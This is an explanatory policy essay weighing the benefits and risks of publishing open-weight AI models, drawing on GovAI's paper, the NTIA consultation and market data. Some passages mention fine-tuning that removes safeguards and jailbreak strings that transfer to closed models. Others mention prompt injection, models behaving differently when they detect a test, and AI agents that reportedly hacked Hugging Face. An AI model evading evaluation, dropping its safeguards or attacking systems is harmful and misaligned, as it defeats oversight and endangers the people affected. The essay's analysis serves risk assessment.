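# Safety researchers' case that open-weight innovation benefits are real but not decisive

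## Open-weight release and the claim about its benefits

Some AI developers keep their models on their own computers and sell access. Others, including Meta and the Chinese firms DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, release open-weight models, which means that anyone can download the weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Start-ups build products on these models, and academics study their inner workings.

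Many AI safety researchers accept that these benefits are real but deny that they settle whether developers should publish their most capable models. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and partner institutions, gives the fullest statement of that view. A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted by others to many tasks. The question has become more pressing since the paper appeared, because open-weight models are now close behind closed ones. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that they lagged by four to seven months in hacking ability, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026).

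### What a download gives that an API does not

A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's outputs, and afterwards they determine how the model responds to any input. Running the model also requires its architecture (the code that specifies how the weights fit together) and some further code that a competent developer can write. The weights are the expensive part, and whoever downloads them gets the product of the whole training run for almost nothing. Seger and colleagues estimated that the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train. The finished model took up about 129 gigabytes and could run on two processors rented for a total of roughly $4 an hour.

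Customers of a closed model usually reach it through a website or an API, which lets their software send requests to the model while it stays on the provider's computers. They see its inputs and outputs, but someone with the weights can do much more.

Users can run an open-weight model privately. A hospital, for example, can process patient records without passing them to an outside firm. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which consulted the public on open weights in 2024, gave healthcare and finance as examples in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). Many large models need specialised machines that most users would have to rent, but this limit is easing. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, describes an open-weight model that Meta published in October 2026, which has 816 billion parameters (individual weights) and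 runs on two of Apple's Mac Studio desktop computers.

People who download an open-weight model can also fine-tune it, meaning train it further to change its behaviour or improve it at a task. Some providers offer fine-tuning through an API, but they can inspect the customer's training data, restrict its content and cap the amount of training, while downloaders face none of these controls. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, lists adaptation to minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking among the uses of fine-tuning.

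People who download an open-weight model can keep using it whatever happens to the company that made it. The provider of a hosted model can change or retire it without its customers' agreement, and governments can also restrict access. In *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, Lambert (2026) wrote in June of an export restriction on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 that amounted to a ban.

### Why a release is hard to take back

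The fact that a developer cannot recall downloaded weights is also the main problem with releasing them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with over 3 million downloads a month. If that model had turned out to have a similar fault, OpenAI could have published a better one, but it could not have recalled the copies.

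Sites that host models can take them down, which deters casual misusers but doesn't remove copies that people already hold or have passed on. The French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. Fixes to a released model are also limited, because users have to choose to install them. Seger and colleagues point out that an ordinary software update makes a program work better, whereas a safety update to a model often removes an ability, so users who want that ability have a reason to keep the old version.

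Open-weight release also weakens safeguards against misuse. Request filters, abuse monitoring and account bans depend on users reaching the model through the provider's computers, so someone running a private copy can leave them out. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but further training can weaken them. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make the work onerous. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that this can happen by accident, when fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data eroded a model's safety training.

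Closed models are not secure either. People regularly jailbreak them, using prompts that get them to break their rules. But the provider of a closed model has a chance to notice, fix the weakness and close the user's account.

The ability to remove a model's safeguards may matter less if most people lack the skill or motive to do it. For the largest models, Tse and colleagues expect the danger to lie mostly with well-resourced actors, because serving and fine-tuning such models takes serious computing power and expertise. This does limit the risk, but less than it appears to, because one capable person can strip the safeguards and share the result, and everyone else then needs only the means to run it.

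The sturdier option is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has less dangerous knowledge for anyone to unlock. Results are mixed so far. Casper and colleagues report that filtering sharply reduced models' knowledge of topics relevant to biological weapons in some experiments, but that one attempt on gpt-oss did not work. They leave open whether filtering can help at all with hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

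### From fully closed to fully open

Developers have options between keeping a model secret and offering it as a public download. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts release options into six levels, and GovAI's paper reproduces the diagram.

| Level | What outsiders get | What the developer still controls | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, sometimes not even news that the model exists | Everything | DeepMind's Gopher |
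| Gradual or staged | Access or stronger versions, step by step | Whether and when the next step comes | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Use through a website or app | Filters, monitoring, who has access | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | Requests from their own software, sometimes fine-tuning | Filters, monitoring, rate limits, who has access | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Weights, but not every component | The parts it holds back, such as training data | Meta's OPT-175B |
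| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | Very little | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

The levels do not quite form a single scale from closed to open. Staged release describes the timing of a release, and it can end with the model fully downloadable, as GPT-2 was after OpenAI released it in four sizes over nine months in 2019. Gating, which restricts access to people the developer has vetted, can apply to an API or a download, but it is much more reliable for an API. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers case by case in 2023, and within about a week they were public. The weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days into a hosted stage that was meant to precede their release. A gated download is therefore closer to an open release than its name suggests.

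Seger and colleagues use "open-source" for the two most open levels, provided that there is no gate. At minimum, the architecture and trained weights must be public. Software developers use the term more strictly. The licence for Llama 2 barred companies with more than 700 million monthly users from using it commercially, and the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, objected to Meta's calling the model open source. GovAI's paper sets licences aside because its subject is risk, and licence terms will not stop a person planning serious harm. Many people still call any model with public weights "open source", though "open-weight" is more accurate for most of them, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In the lecture *Open Language Models* (2026), Lambert likewise reserves "open source" for models released with their training data and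 code, and calls the rest "open weights". In this stricter vocabulary, GovAI's "open-source" means "open-weight", because the paper's concern begins once the weights are public, whether or not the data and code come with them.

### What GovAI's paper claims

Seger and colleagues concede that open release has so far brought substantial net benefits for most software and most AI development. They worry about highly capable models, which they define as those that perform well across a broad range of cognitive tasks, often as well as a human or better. They argue that some of these models may pose risks, such as help with building biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure, that are extreme enough to outweigh the benefits of publishing them. They say developers should not publish those models, "at least initially", and should look for other ways of sharing them that serve "some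 of the same" goals with less risk.

A model that is too dangerous to publish this year may become safe to publish once defences improve. Because publishing a model's weights can't be undone, a developer that waits gives up some benefit for a while but can still publish later.

The paper states in a footnote that it is not calling any existing model too risky or making any prediction about the next generation. This is a little hard to square with an earlier passage, which calls it prudent to assume that the next generation could be capable enough to make specific extreme risks real. The two are compatible if the earlier passage is advice about preparation rather than a forecast, though the distinction is slight. The paper has more than twenty authors, and its first page cautions that authorship does not imply that each of them endorses every claim. They summarize their advice mildly as "make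 open-source decisions with care".

By late 2026 the position had supporters with different interests. Z.ai gives away the weights of its GLM models, yet its staff co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, which sets out the benefits of openness at length and then states that they do not by themselves determine whether a developer should publish a given frontier model. The framework also cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that the benefits may outweigh the added risk, but omits the original sentence's restriction to models "not capable enough to be dangerous". That sentence also says the answer depends on how much risk the decision-makers will tolerate.

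Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial stake. In *Our position on open-weights models*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and denies that the company ever advocated a ban. But in September 2026 Anthropic went further than the 2023 footnote, arguing that an existing model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, poses a major cyberattack risk because anyone can download and modify it, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. The same article cites Elizabeth Seger, lead author of the GovAI paper, who considers the clearest argument for open models to be that they prevent a mass concentration of power.

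### The comparison that decides a case

It is tempting to weigh all the good that open release does against all the harm. That is the wrong sum, because a developer that holds back its weights can still share the model in some other way, and much of the good may arrive regardless. The formula and numbers below are a reconstruction of the argument; GovAI gives neither. Let B stand for the benefit to society and R for the expected harm, in the same units. Open release beats an alternative only if

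B_open − B_alternative > R_open − R_alternative

Suppose that publishing a model's weights would bring benefits of 100 and expected harm of 50, while an API with extra access for researchers would bring benefits of 80 and expected harm of 10. Publishing would add 20 in benefits but 40 in expected harm, so the developer should withhold the weights. Publishing would still have a net benefit of 50, but the API's would be 70. If the expected harm from publishing were 25 instead, the extra harm would be only 15, and publishing would be the better choice.

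This is how someone can grant every benefit of open weights and still oppose a particular release. The conclusion depends heavily on the figure of 80. If the API is expensive, or the provider gives researchers little access, the alternative might be worth only 40. Publishing would then add 60, and an extra harm of 40 would no longer justify withholding the weights. The harm on the right-hand side should be measured the same way, since harm that people could do anyway with closed models or a search engine is no reason to withhold weights. NTIA similarly defines the marginal benefits and risks of open weights as differences from closed models and other technology.

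The arithmetic leaves out how the harm is distributed and when it occurs. An expected harm of 50 could mean steady, low-level fraud or a one-in-a-hundred chance of a disaster with a harm of 5,000, and a cautious government would treat those differently. If 100 and 80 are yearly figures, waiting a year gives up 20 in benefits and the developer can still publish afterwards, whereas a developer that publishes now cannot reverse the decision if it has underestimated the harm. But the 80 depends on somebody providing the access, and Seger and colleagues concede that their alternatives do not necessarily make up for everything lost by not publishing.

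## How GovAI weighs the benefits against the dangers

Seger and colleagues examine three benefits that open-source software has brought: outside scrutiny, faster progress and wider control over the technology. For each, they ask how much of the benefit carries over to highly capable models. Usually some of it does, and the amount matters because giving up a small benefit does little harm.

### Outside evaluation

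When a program's code is public, far more people can look for faults than its developer could employ. Seger and colleagues think this matters less for simple bugs in AI products, such as a login failure or a leak of user data, because outsiders can often report these without the weights and the developer can fix them easily. They concede that limited access makes bugs harder to find, and that users of open models can write their own fixes and send them to the developer.

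Open weights are more useful for finding problems that nobody anticipated. Models can have abilities that their developers didn't plan or notice, and people sometimes discover them months after release, through a clever prompt or by connecting the model to other software. Some abilities appear only after fine-tuning, so evaluators need to alter the model to find them. A large and varied group of evaluators will find more. But public weights also let people search for dangerous abilities in order to use them, and a developer could in principle give evaluators deep access without giving it to everyone.

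### Three kinds of progress

The paper divides AI progress into three kinds. Openness helps all three, but it helps most with integration progress, which means finding new applications for existing models and adapting the models to them. Developers who have the weights and full documentation can fine-tune a model for their product and test the two together as much as they like. The paper's example is a language tutor that combines Duolingo with ChatGPT. This supports the argument only weakly, because ChatGPT is a closed product, so some integration happens without public weights.

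Open weights also help safety research, but how much depends on the kind of research. People who measure what models can do often need only to send prompts and read the answers. Alignment researchers, who try to make models behave as people intend, usually need to fine-tune them. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings and need nearly full access. In 2023 Seger and colleagues thought that interpretability methods were too immature to apply to the largest models, and that academics often lacked the computing power to run such models. Computing power is now less of an obstacle, at least to running a model. The large model that Meta published in October 2026 fits on two desktop computers. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026) goes further than GovAI's paper and argues that science needs fully open models, whose developers publish more than the weights.

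Openness does least to advance frontier capabilities. Seger and colleagues put the computing cost of training a new foundation model at $10 million to $100 million in 2023 and cited a projection of $1 billion to $10 billion in the coming years. Good training data was running short, and the leading laboratories employed much of the talent. Outsiders could still contribute ideas, and more people would gain skills by working with open models, but the researchers expected frontier advances to come almost entirely from frontier laboratories in leading countries.

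The paper also questions whether faster capability progress is a benefit at all. It is a benefit only if openness speeds up beneficial uses more than it adds to the risk. Someone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast would count faster progress as a drawback.

Evidence on whether releasing an open model stimulates research is thin. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) tracked language-model researchers' contributions to GitHub, a code-sharing site, around the release of Meta's LLaMA. Their activity fell in the week of the release, perhaps because they were trying out the new model, and then grew. The study suggests that an open model may prompt further research, but its data and method do not support a strong causal claim.

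### What open models are worth to their users

The economic benefits are easier to measure. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied usage from May to September 2025 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through one interface. Open models cost about 84% less per token (a word or part of a word) than closed ones, weighted by usage. Their scores were about 90% as high on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. Competition explains much of the price difference, since any firm with enough computing power can offer an open model. Sixteen providers offered DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5.

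Customers still mostly bought closed models. Open models handled about 21% of tokens and earned about 4% of revenue. Nagle and Yue estimated that customers across the whole market would have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 if they had switched to an open model wherever one was cheaper and scored better than the closed model they used. They also ran the comparison in reverse, moving users of open models to closed ones, and got a value of only $350 million to $1.23 billion.

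The smaller estimate is more relevant to GovAI's argument because it approximates what existing users would lose if only closed models were available. The $24.8 billion is a saving that people could have had but mostly did not take. Nagle and Yue suggest that the cost of switching, trust in familiar brands or wariness of foreign models may explain this. The closed models may also have been better in ways the benchmarks don't measure, in which case part of the saving is illusory.

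Neither figure should carry much weight by itself. Both extrapolate from a platform with just under 1% of the market, and they leave out fine-tuned models and private copies, where much of the integration progress should be. The smaller one also assumes that closed models would cost the same if open models did not exist, though they might cost more. Nagle is affiliated with the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software.

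Adoption has grown a good deal since then. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, reported in 2026 that open models accounted for roughly a third of usage, though only 4% of revenue. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (2026), an investor's analysis, put their share at 69.1% of OpenRouter tokens from named models in a single week. In July the five most used models on OpenRouter were all open-weight and all Chinese, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). OpenRouter attracts developers who like to try different models, so its figures probably overstate the share of open models in the wider market. Many of its customers are companies, but the token counts do not separate start-ups from other customers.

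Axios's reporting fits GovAI's verdict on integration well. It describes businesses using cheaper models for routine coding, summaries, data extraction and customer service, and keeping the expensive ones for their hardest problems. Cheap weights do not make deployment easy, however. Carey writes in *Mozilla Report* that large companies still struggle to get open models into production.

How much openness has lowered prices is less certain. Carey reports that running a model of GPT-4's class now costs $0.40 per million tokens, down from $20 three years ago, and that Mozilla credits open-weight releases with most of the drop. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites the same Mozilla report for a six- to fifty-fold fall, so Carey's figures are at the top of that range. Closed models can also be cheap. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases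 of DeepSeek R1*, reports that running the same set of tests cost $640 with xAI's closed Grok 4.5, $712 with the open GLM-5.2 and $2,437 with Kimi K3, an open model from Moonshot AI.

### Chinese laboratories and the frontier

Chinese open-weight models seem to count against GovAI's prediction that openness would add little at the frontier. DeepSeek's R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 at mathematical and scientific reasoning on its release in January 2025. DeepSeek put the computing cost of its base model at about $5.6 million, and a later account gave $294,000 for the reinforcement learning that followed. Taboga compares these figures with outside estimates of $79 million for GPT-4 and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The base-model figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, and some analysts have doubted DeepSeek's claims. In July 2026, Kimi K3 ranked third on a broad index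 of model performance, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

The DeepSeek and Moonshot models show that a laboratory can get close to the frontier and then publish its weights. GovAI's claim was about whether publishing weights helps people outside the leading laboratories push the frontier forward, and DeepSeek and Moonshot are not volunteer communities. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers for a while because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them. The 2023 paper described much the same shortage, but among developers outside the laboratories.

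Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is a popular way to make open models more capable. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* describes it as a way to copy performance from closed models, and argues that it is becoming harder as the valuable part of training moves into environments that closed laboratories can hide. If open models depend heavily on distillation, they follow the frontier and do little to advance it.

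The 2023 paper's account of competition looks weaker. It covers the ideas that outsiders might feed back to a leading laboratory, but has less on what happens when a rival gives away a model that is nearly as good. After R1, American laboratories released open-weight models of their own, and after Kimi K3 they brought out new products quickly, according to Taboga. Some of that pressure may well have moved the frontier, but it is hard to attribute to openness, since a strong closed model from China could have provoked a similar response. So the prediction has held up reasonably well as a claim about who makes frontier advances, but the evidence doesn't settle how much open releases spur those laboratories on.

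### Four senses of democratising AI

Supporters often say that open release "democratises" AI. Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, for example, defended the release of Stable Diffusion as an alternative to control by "a centralized, unelected entity". Seger and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "democratising" AI.

Democratising development means letting more people help to design and build AI. Openness serves this best, because anyone with the skill can examine a model, change it and learn from it. But few have the resources to train a leading model from scratch, and open-source communities are fairly uniform in income, culture, gender and geography. The company that published the model also benefits, because it can build other people's improvements into its own products and hire developers who already know its tools. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimated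 that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its short-term cost to a developer, and concluded that longer-term considerations play a central role. This is consistent with GovAI's suspicion that companies can use openness to gain influence as well as to share it.

Democratising use means letting more people use AI and benefit from it. Open weights help because developers can adapt a model to needs its maker ignored, though most people also need a simple interface. Seger and colleagues add that people can benefit from a system without having access to it. For example, a tool that designs drugs might also design poisons, so a few trusted people could run it while everyone has access to the medicines. This approach works less well for tools whose value comes from people using them for their own purposes.

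Openness helps to democratise profits, or spread the money widely, because users don't have to pay the developer for the model and rival products built on it put pressure on the large companies. The low revenue share of open models suggests that their users keep much of the value. But Taboga argues that open weights mostly move profits around within the industry, because big companies also have customers, distribution and computing capacity, which downloading a model does not replace. In the days around Kimi K3's release, shares in the Chinese developers Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.ai) and MiniMax fell by 35% and 17%, whereas futures tied to OpenAI and Anthropic fell by 5% and 2%. Both Chinese firms publish weights themselves, so the heaviest losses fell on other open-weight developers. Company earnings reports and renewed fighting between the US and Iran also affected markets in those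 days, and Taboga does not treat the falls as proof that the release caused them.

Interconnects offers a more optimistic forecast, in which a few closed laboratories form an oligopoly but open models create more value in total, shared among many firms.

Democratising governance means giving the public influence over decisions about AI, and openness contributes least to this. Publishing a model's weights moves some decisions from the company to the small part of the population that can work with those weights. The company also decides by itself to publish, although that decision affects everyone. Seger and colleagues look instead to regulation and public deliberation.

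Despite these reservations, Elizabeth Seger, now at the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, ranks the prevention of concentrated power first among the arguments for open models. The remark comes from MIT Technology Review's article *Open models have real benefits. Do they outweigh the risks?* (October 2026), which *Media Monitor* summarises. This need not mean she has changed her mind, because a large enough danger can outweigh even the best argument for openness. But preventing concentrated power is also the benefit that an API is least able to provide, since whoever runs the API keeps the power to set its terms, however generous they are today. The essay *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* likewise accepts that a variety of models may reduce the concentration of power, but complains that self-interest drives much of the debate.

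### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

For ordinary software, publishing the code and disclosing its flaws often helps defenders more than attackers. The case that the dangers of open weights can outweigh the benefits starts from the claim that AI is different. Seger and colleagues explain the difference using five factors from AI governance researchers Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, who studied the offence-defence balance of publishing research.

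The first factor is whether people could have got the same knowledge anyway. When someone publishes a flaw in a web server along with a patch, attackers learn little because they could probably have found the flaw themselves. Few attackers could train a highly capable model, so publishing the weights gives them much more. The weights can also expose weaknesses in other models. Researchers used two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, to generate strings of characters that make a model obey harmful requests, and the method also worked against GPT-4, Bard and Claude. Publishing weights can also give defenders something they lacked. *Media Monitor* reports that when OpenAI's agents hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the platform's staff used an open model to analyse the attack because their questions set off the security filters of closed ones.

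The second factor is whether people can put the knowledge to use. An attacker needs some skill to exploit a flaw in a web server. Seger and colleagues estimate that a graduate-level course in machine learning is enough to fine-tune a model, though experience helps. They also estimate that training the largest Llama 2 model cost at least $1.7 million, while answering a 750-word prompt cost 0.2 to 6 cents. Even at 6 cents, $1.7 million would pay for about 28 million prompts. These are 2023 prices, but the argument depends on the ratio between the two costs. Once the weights are public, an attacker can use the model without paying to train it, and may not need many prompts to find a single serious flaw in a power grid's software.

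The third factor is how many additional people will help with the defence. Published software can attract volunteers who fix it. Research on a model's safety problems takes more time and computing power, so fewer of the people who download the weights can help.

The fourth is whether good solutions exist. A software patch usually removes the flaw completely. With a model, the developer may not know which part causes the problem, or the problem may run throughout the training data. Models also struggle to tell their user's instructions from those an attacker has hidden in a document (prompt injection), and no simple patch fixes this. Some misuse calls for changes in society, not in the model.

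The last factor is how easily a solution spreads. Software can update automatically, but a developer cannot make people replace a model they have downloaded.

This last contrast is too simple. Elsewhere in the paper, Seger and colleagues write that people who build on open-source software usually fail to install patches. The patching system came under much greater strain in autumn 2026. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a "Black October" of critical vulnerabilities and overworked response teams, although Lambert thinks the strain may be a sign that the system is working.

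If software patches spread slowly, the disadvantage of models compared with software is smaller than the paper implies. But slow patching would also make open weights riskier, because attackers may use a published model to find flaws in other people's software. The longer those flaws stay open, the more harm an attacker can do with a model that is good at finding them.

Seger and colleagues call their conclusion tentative. The balance between offence and defence varies with the model, its use and the parts that the developer publishes, and defences may improve. They still hold that opening AI favours offence more than opening software does. But openness has worked out well for software, so a model could favour offence more than software does and still be worth publishing.

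## What safety organisations told the US government, and the marginal-risk objection

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI called for a study of what, if anything, the US government should do about open weights. NTIA, which conducted the study, asked for public comment in February 2024. Its request cited Seger and colleagues' paper and received 332 comments. Several safety-minded commenters argued much as the paper does, granting the benefits of openness but asking for limits on the most dangerous models. They disagreed about where those limits should fall and how sure a developer has to be before publishing.

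### Where the safety-minded commenters drew the line

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), which works mainly on the danger that people will lose control of AI systems smarter than themselves, proposed the strictest rule. It wanted developers to release the weights of future models only if they could be confident that this would not cause significant harm. MIRI thought the models of March 2024 were probably too weak to cause a catastrophe. It also granted that open weights let many more outside researchers study how models work and how to make them safer, and it considered this an important reason to make current models more open.

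That condition is hard to meet. MIRI describes a test for misuse in which an evaluator tries to get the model's help with a dangerous task, such as developing a biological weapon, using every feasible technique for drawing out its abilities. If the evaluator fails, the model may be safe to publish. But MIRI argues that nobody can yet establish the limits of a model's abilities, and that a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Fine-tuning could also add an ability that the model lacked when it was tested. The rule would therefore amount to a ban on publishing powerful models until evaluation improves considerably. MIRI puts the burden of proof on developers because it believes that imposing extreme risks on people without their consent is wrong.

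The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) makes two main recommendations. The government should get better at predicting when highly capable AI will arrive, and it should prevent the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. The published summary does not define "high-risk", so it is unclear how much the second recommendation would forbid. The similarly named Center for AI Safety is a different organisation, and there is no known comment from it.

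The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* was more precise about which abilities could justify restrictions. A model would have to make it much easier either to bring back dangerous viruses that are extinct or exist only in laboratories, or to create new or enhanced agents that could start a pandemic. The centre wanted the government to test models for both abilities and to prepare narrow export controls, but not to impose them in 2024. Such controls can cover publishing files as well as shipping goods. The centre agreed that open models bring significant social benefits, including to public health, and that they let independent experts test for risks, though it thought experts could also test closed models if given suitable access.

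The evidence of danger at the time was thin, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security acknowledged. In several small studies, people with access to a leading language model were not significantly better at planning a biological attack than people with a search engine. In OpenAI's study, experts with GPT-4 scored higher for accuracy on all five measures, but the differences were not statistically significant. Small studies can easily miss a real effect, so these results are weak evidence for or against the danger.

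The centre worried more about what people might add to a model after its release. The developers of Evo, an open model that designs DNA, RNA and proteins, had excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (which include humans, other animals and plants) from its training data. Within a month of the release, someone had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of adeno-associated viruses, which infect humans. These viruses are not known to cause disease, so the episode shows only how quickly outsiders can reverse such a precaution. Evo had 7 billion parameters, while the executive order's definition of a dangerous model started at "tens of billions", so a rule based on size would not have covered it.

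In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, Withers (2024) suggested that, for as long as the US kept its lead, it encourage the spread of open-weight models near or slightly ahead of China's and discourage the spread of the most advanced American ones. Withers works at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank. He granted that open weights help researchers examine models, let developers customise them and free customers from dependence on one supplier. But he pointed out that Chinese laboratories can download models that US chip export controls are meant to stop them from training.

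Chinese companies now publish models only months behind the frontier, so the same rule would let American companies publish far more than it did in 2024. The rule also does little about terrorists and criminals, who can download Chinese models as easily as American ones.

### The demand for evidence

Other commenters thought the safety organisations had placed the burden of proof on the wrong side. In a comment published by Stanford HAI (2024), 21 scholars writing in a personal capacity asked the government to judge open models by their marginal risk. They argued that anyone who claims open weights are dangerous should have to show how they differ from closed models, search engines, Wikipedia and other existing tools. A proper assessment, in their view, should identify a specific threat, describe existing attacks and defences, give evidence that open models make the threat worse, explain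 how well society could cope, and state its assumptions.

They then reviewed research on seven kinds of misuse and found no persuasive evidence of marginal risk for six of them, including biological weapons, hacking and disinformation. This finding is about the quality of the studies, since a study that ignores what people could already do with a search engine can't establish whether the marginal risk is large or small. The scholars accepted that concern about misuse was warranted, but wanted to wait for better evidence before placing strict requirements on developers.

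The exception was child sexual abuse material, for which one complete analysis had found a marginal risk that nobody had satisfactorily addressed. In preliminary assessments, the scholars also rated the marginal risk as considerable for sexual images made without the subject's consent. But people make such images with fairly small models, and NTIA notes that these are well below the size in the executive order's definition. The best-documented harm from open weights in 2024 therefore had little to do with the highly capable models that worry GovAI.

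The scholars' other preliminary assessment, that open models added little risk in the automated discovery of software flaws, has held up less well. They based this partly on defenders' use of AI. AI has since become much better at hacking, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. However, OpenAI had not published the weights of the agents behind it, so the attack is weak evidence of how much open weights add to the danger.

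The scholars also thought restrictions would reduce the benefits of open models. A 2023 index had found that developers of major open models were more transparent than developers of closed models on nine of 13 dimensions. A flaw in a closed model can affect every product that runs on it, whereas companies can customise open models in different ways. Stanford HAI's commenters conceded that this last benefit was limited, because most developers build on the same few open models.

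Castro (2024), writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, went further and argued that restrictions would fail. His main precedent was encryption. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting messages, when US law restricted exports of strong encryption. The government investigated him and eventually dropped the case. According to Castro, policymakers came to see that the controls hurt American users and companies without keeping encryption from criminals. He expected the same with AI, and predicted that developers would move abroad, China would fill the gap, and the US would lose influence over the technology. He wanted the government to regulate particular high-risk uses instead.

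The comparison with encryption is only partly convincing. One capable programmer could write PGP, but few organisations can afford to train a leading model, so the supply of models is easier to control. However, some of those organisations are Chinese companies that American law doesn't bind. Castro was right that China would become a leading source of open models, although it did so without the American restrictions he thought would cause it. This weakens his claim that restrictions would be harmful, but supports his claim that the US cannot stop open models by itself.

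### NTIA's decision to wait

NTIA reported in July 2024 that there was not enough evidence to justify restricting open weights or to rule out ever restricting them. It advised the government not to impose restrictions for now, but to monitor the risks and be ready to act.

The agency adopted the marginal-risk test and made it stricter. A risk does not count if smaller models pose it equally. If the government is considering restrictions, the risk must also go beyond what already-released models make possible.

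Monitoring would focus on closed models, because open ones tend to gain the same abilities later, after an interval NTIA called the "policymaking runway". Officials would choose warning signs for each risk, set thresholds and decide in advance what to do when a model crossed one. In the agency's example, AI helps someone make a weapon, and the response depends on how much training the person needs and how hard the materials are to get. If someone with a specialised master's degree could do it with materials anyone can legally order from a specialist supplier, the government should consider restricting either the models or the materials. If it took a doctorate and the supplier were lightly regulated, the government would do nothing.

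This plan is sensible, but NTIA itself pointed out a large gap in it. Most research covers models that are already public, so evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after it was too late to impose one. NTIA also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively.

In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that had commissioned the report. His administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, encourages open models and lets developers decide whether to publish them. It also keeps part of the monitoring idea by calling for the government to evaluate the most capable systems for national-security risks. The government has been willing to restrict models since then, but the export restriction on Claude Fable 5 that Lambert described in June 2026 applied to a closed model.

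### What one developer's restraint achieves

Suppose a company has a model it considers too risky to publish, but a competitor has already published a similar one. In the earlier numerical example, publishing added 20 in benefits and 40 in expected harm. If the competitor's model already accounts for nine-tenths of each, publishing the second model would add only 2 in benefits and 4 in expected harm. Withholding it would still be better, but only by 2 instead of 20.

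The added risks and benefits of another model need not shrink equally, either. A criminal needs only one capable model, so a second adds little danger unless it is better at something harmful. Ordinary users may gain more from a second model, which could handle their language better or save them from relying on one supplier. The case for publishing a model therefore gets stronger once a similarly capable one is public.

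A developer can repeat this reasoning indefinitely. If each release only has to be acceptable compared with the last, ten releases that each add 4 units of expected harm will add 40 in total, even though nobody approved an increase of that size. NTIA warned that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute another that is equally unsafe. Its thresholds would help because they concern what people can do with AI in total, however small the latest increase.

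Restraint matters most when a company's model can do something no open model can. The effect then depends on how long others take to catch up.

### How quickly open models catch up

In 2024, MIRI estimated that open models were about two years behind closed ones, based on the time between OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which it dated to March 2022, and Mixtral 8x7B in December 2023. It called this method naive. NTIA quotes shorter estimates from other commenters, including Stability AI, which publishes open models, and Unlearn.AI.

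| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2024 | GPT-3.5 and Mixtral 8x7B | About 2 years |
| Center for AI Policy, 2024 | Benchmark scores of leading open and closed models | About 1.5 years |
| Unlearn.AI, 2024 | OpenAI's models and similar open ones | 6 months to 1 year |
| Stability AI, 2024 | GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 | About 8 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Hacking ability | 4 to 7 months |

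These figures are less comparable than they look. To get eight months, Stability AI must have dated GPT-3.5 to about November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT. That starting date accounts for more than half of the difference between its estimate and MIRI's. The British figure covers only hacking, while the others cover general performance. The figures therefore don't show that the gap has shrunk from 24 months to about five.

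Still, open models have caught up faster than MIRI expected. It suggested that open models similar to the closed ones of March 2024 might appear by early 2026. By early 2025, DeepSeek's R1 had caught up with o1, a closed model that did not exist when MIRI wrote. Withers thought the gap might widen because training was getting more expensive, laboratories were keeping their methods secret and good data was running short. Those pressures were real, but they did not stop DeepSeek or Moonshot from getting close to the frontier.

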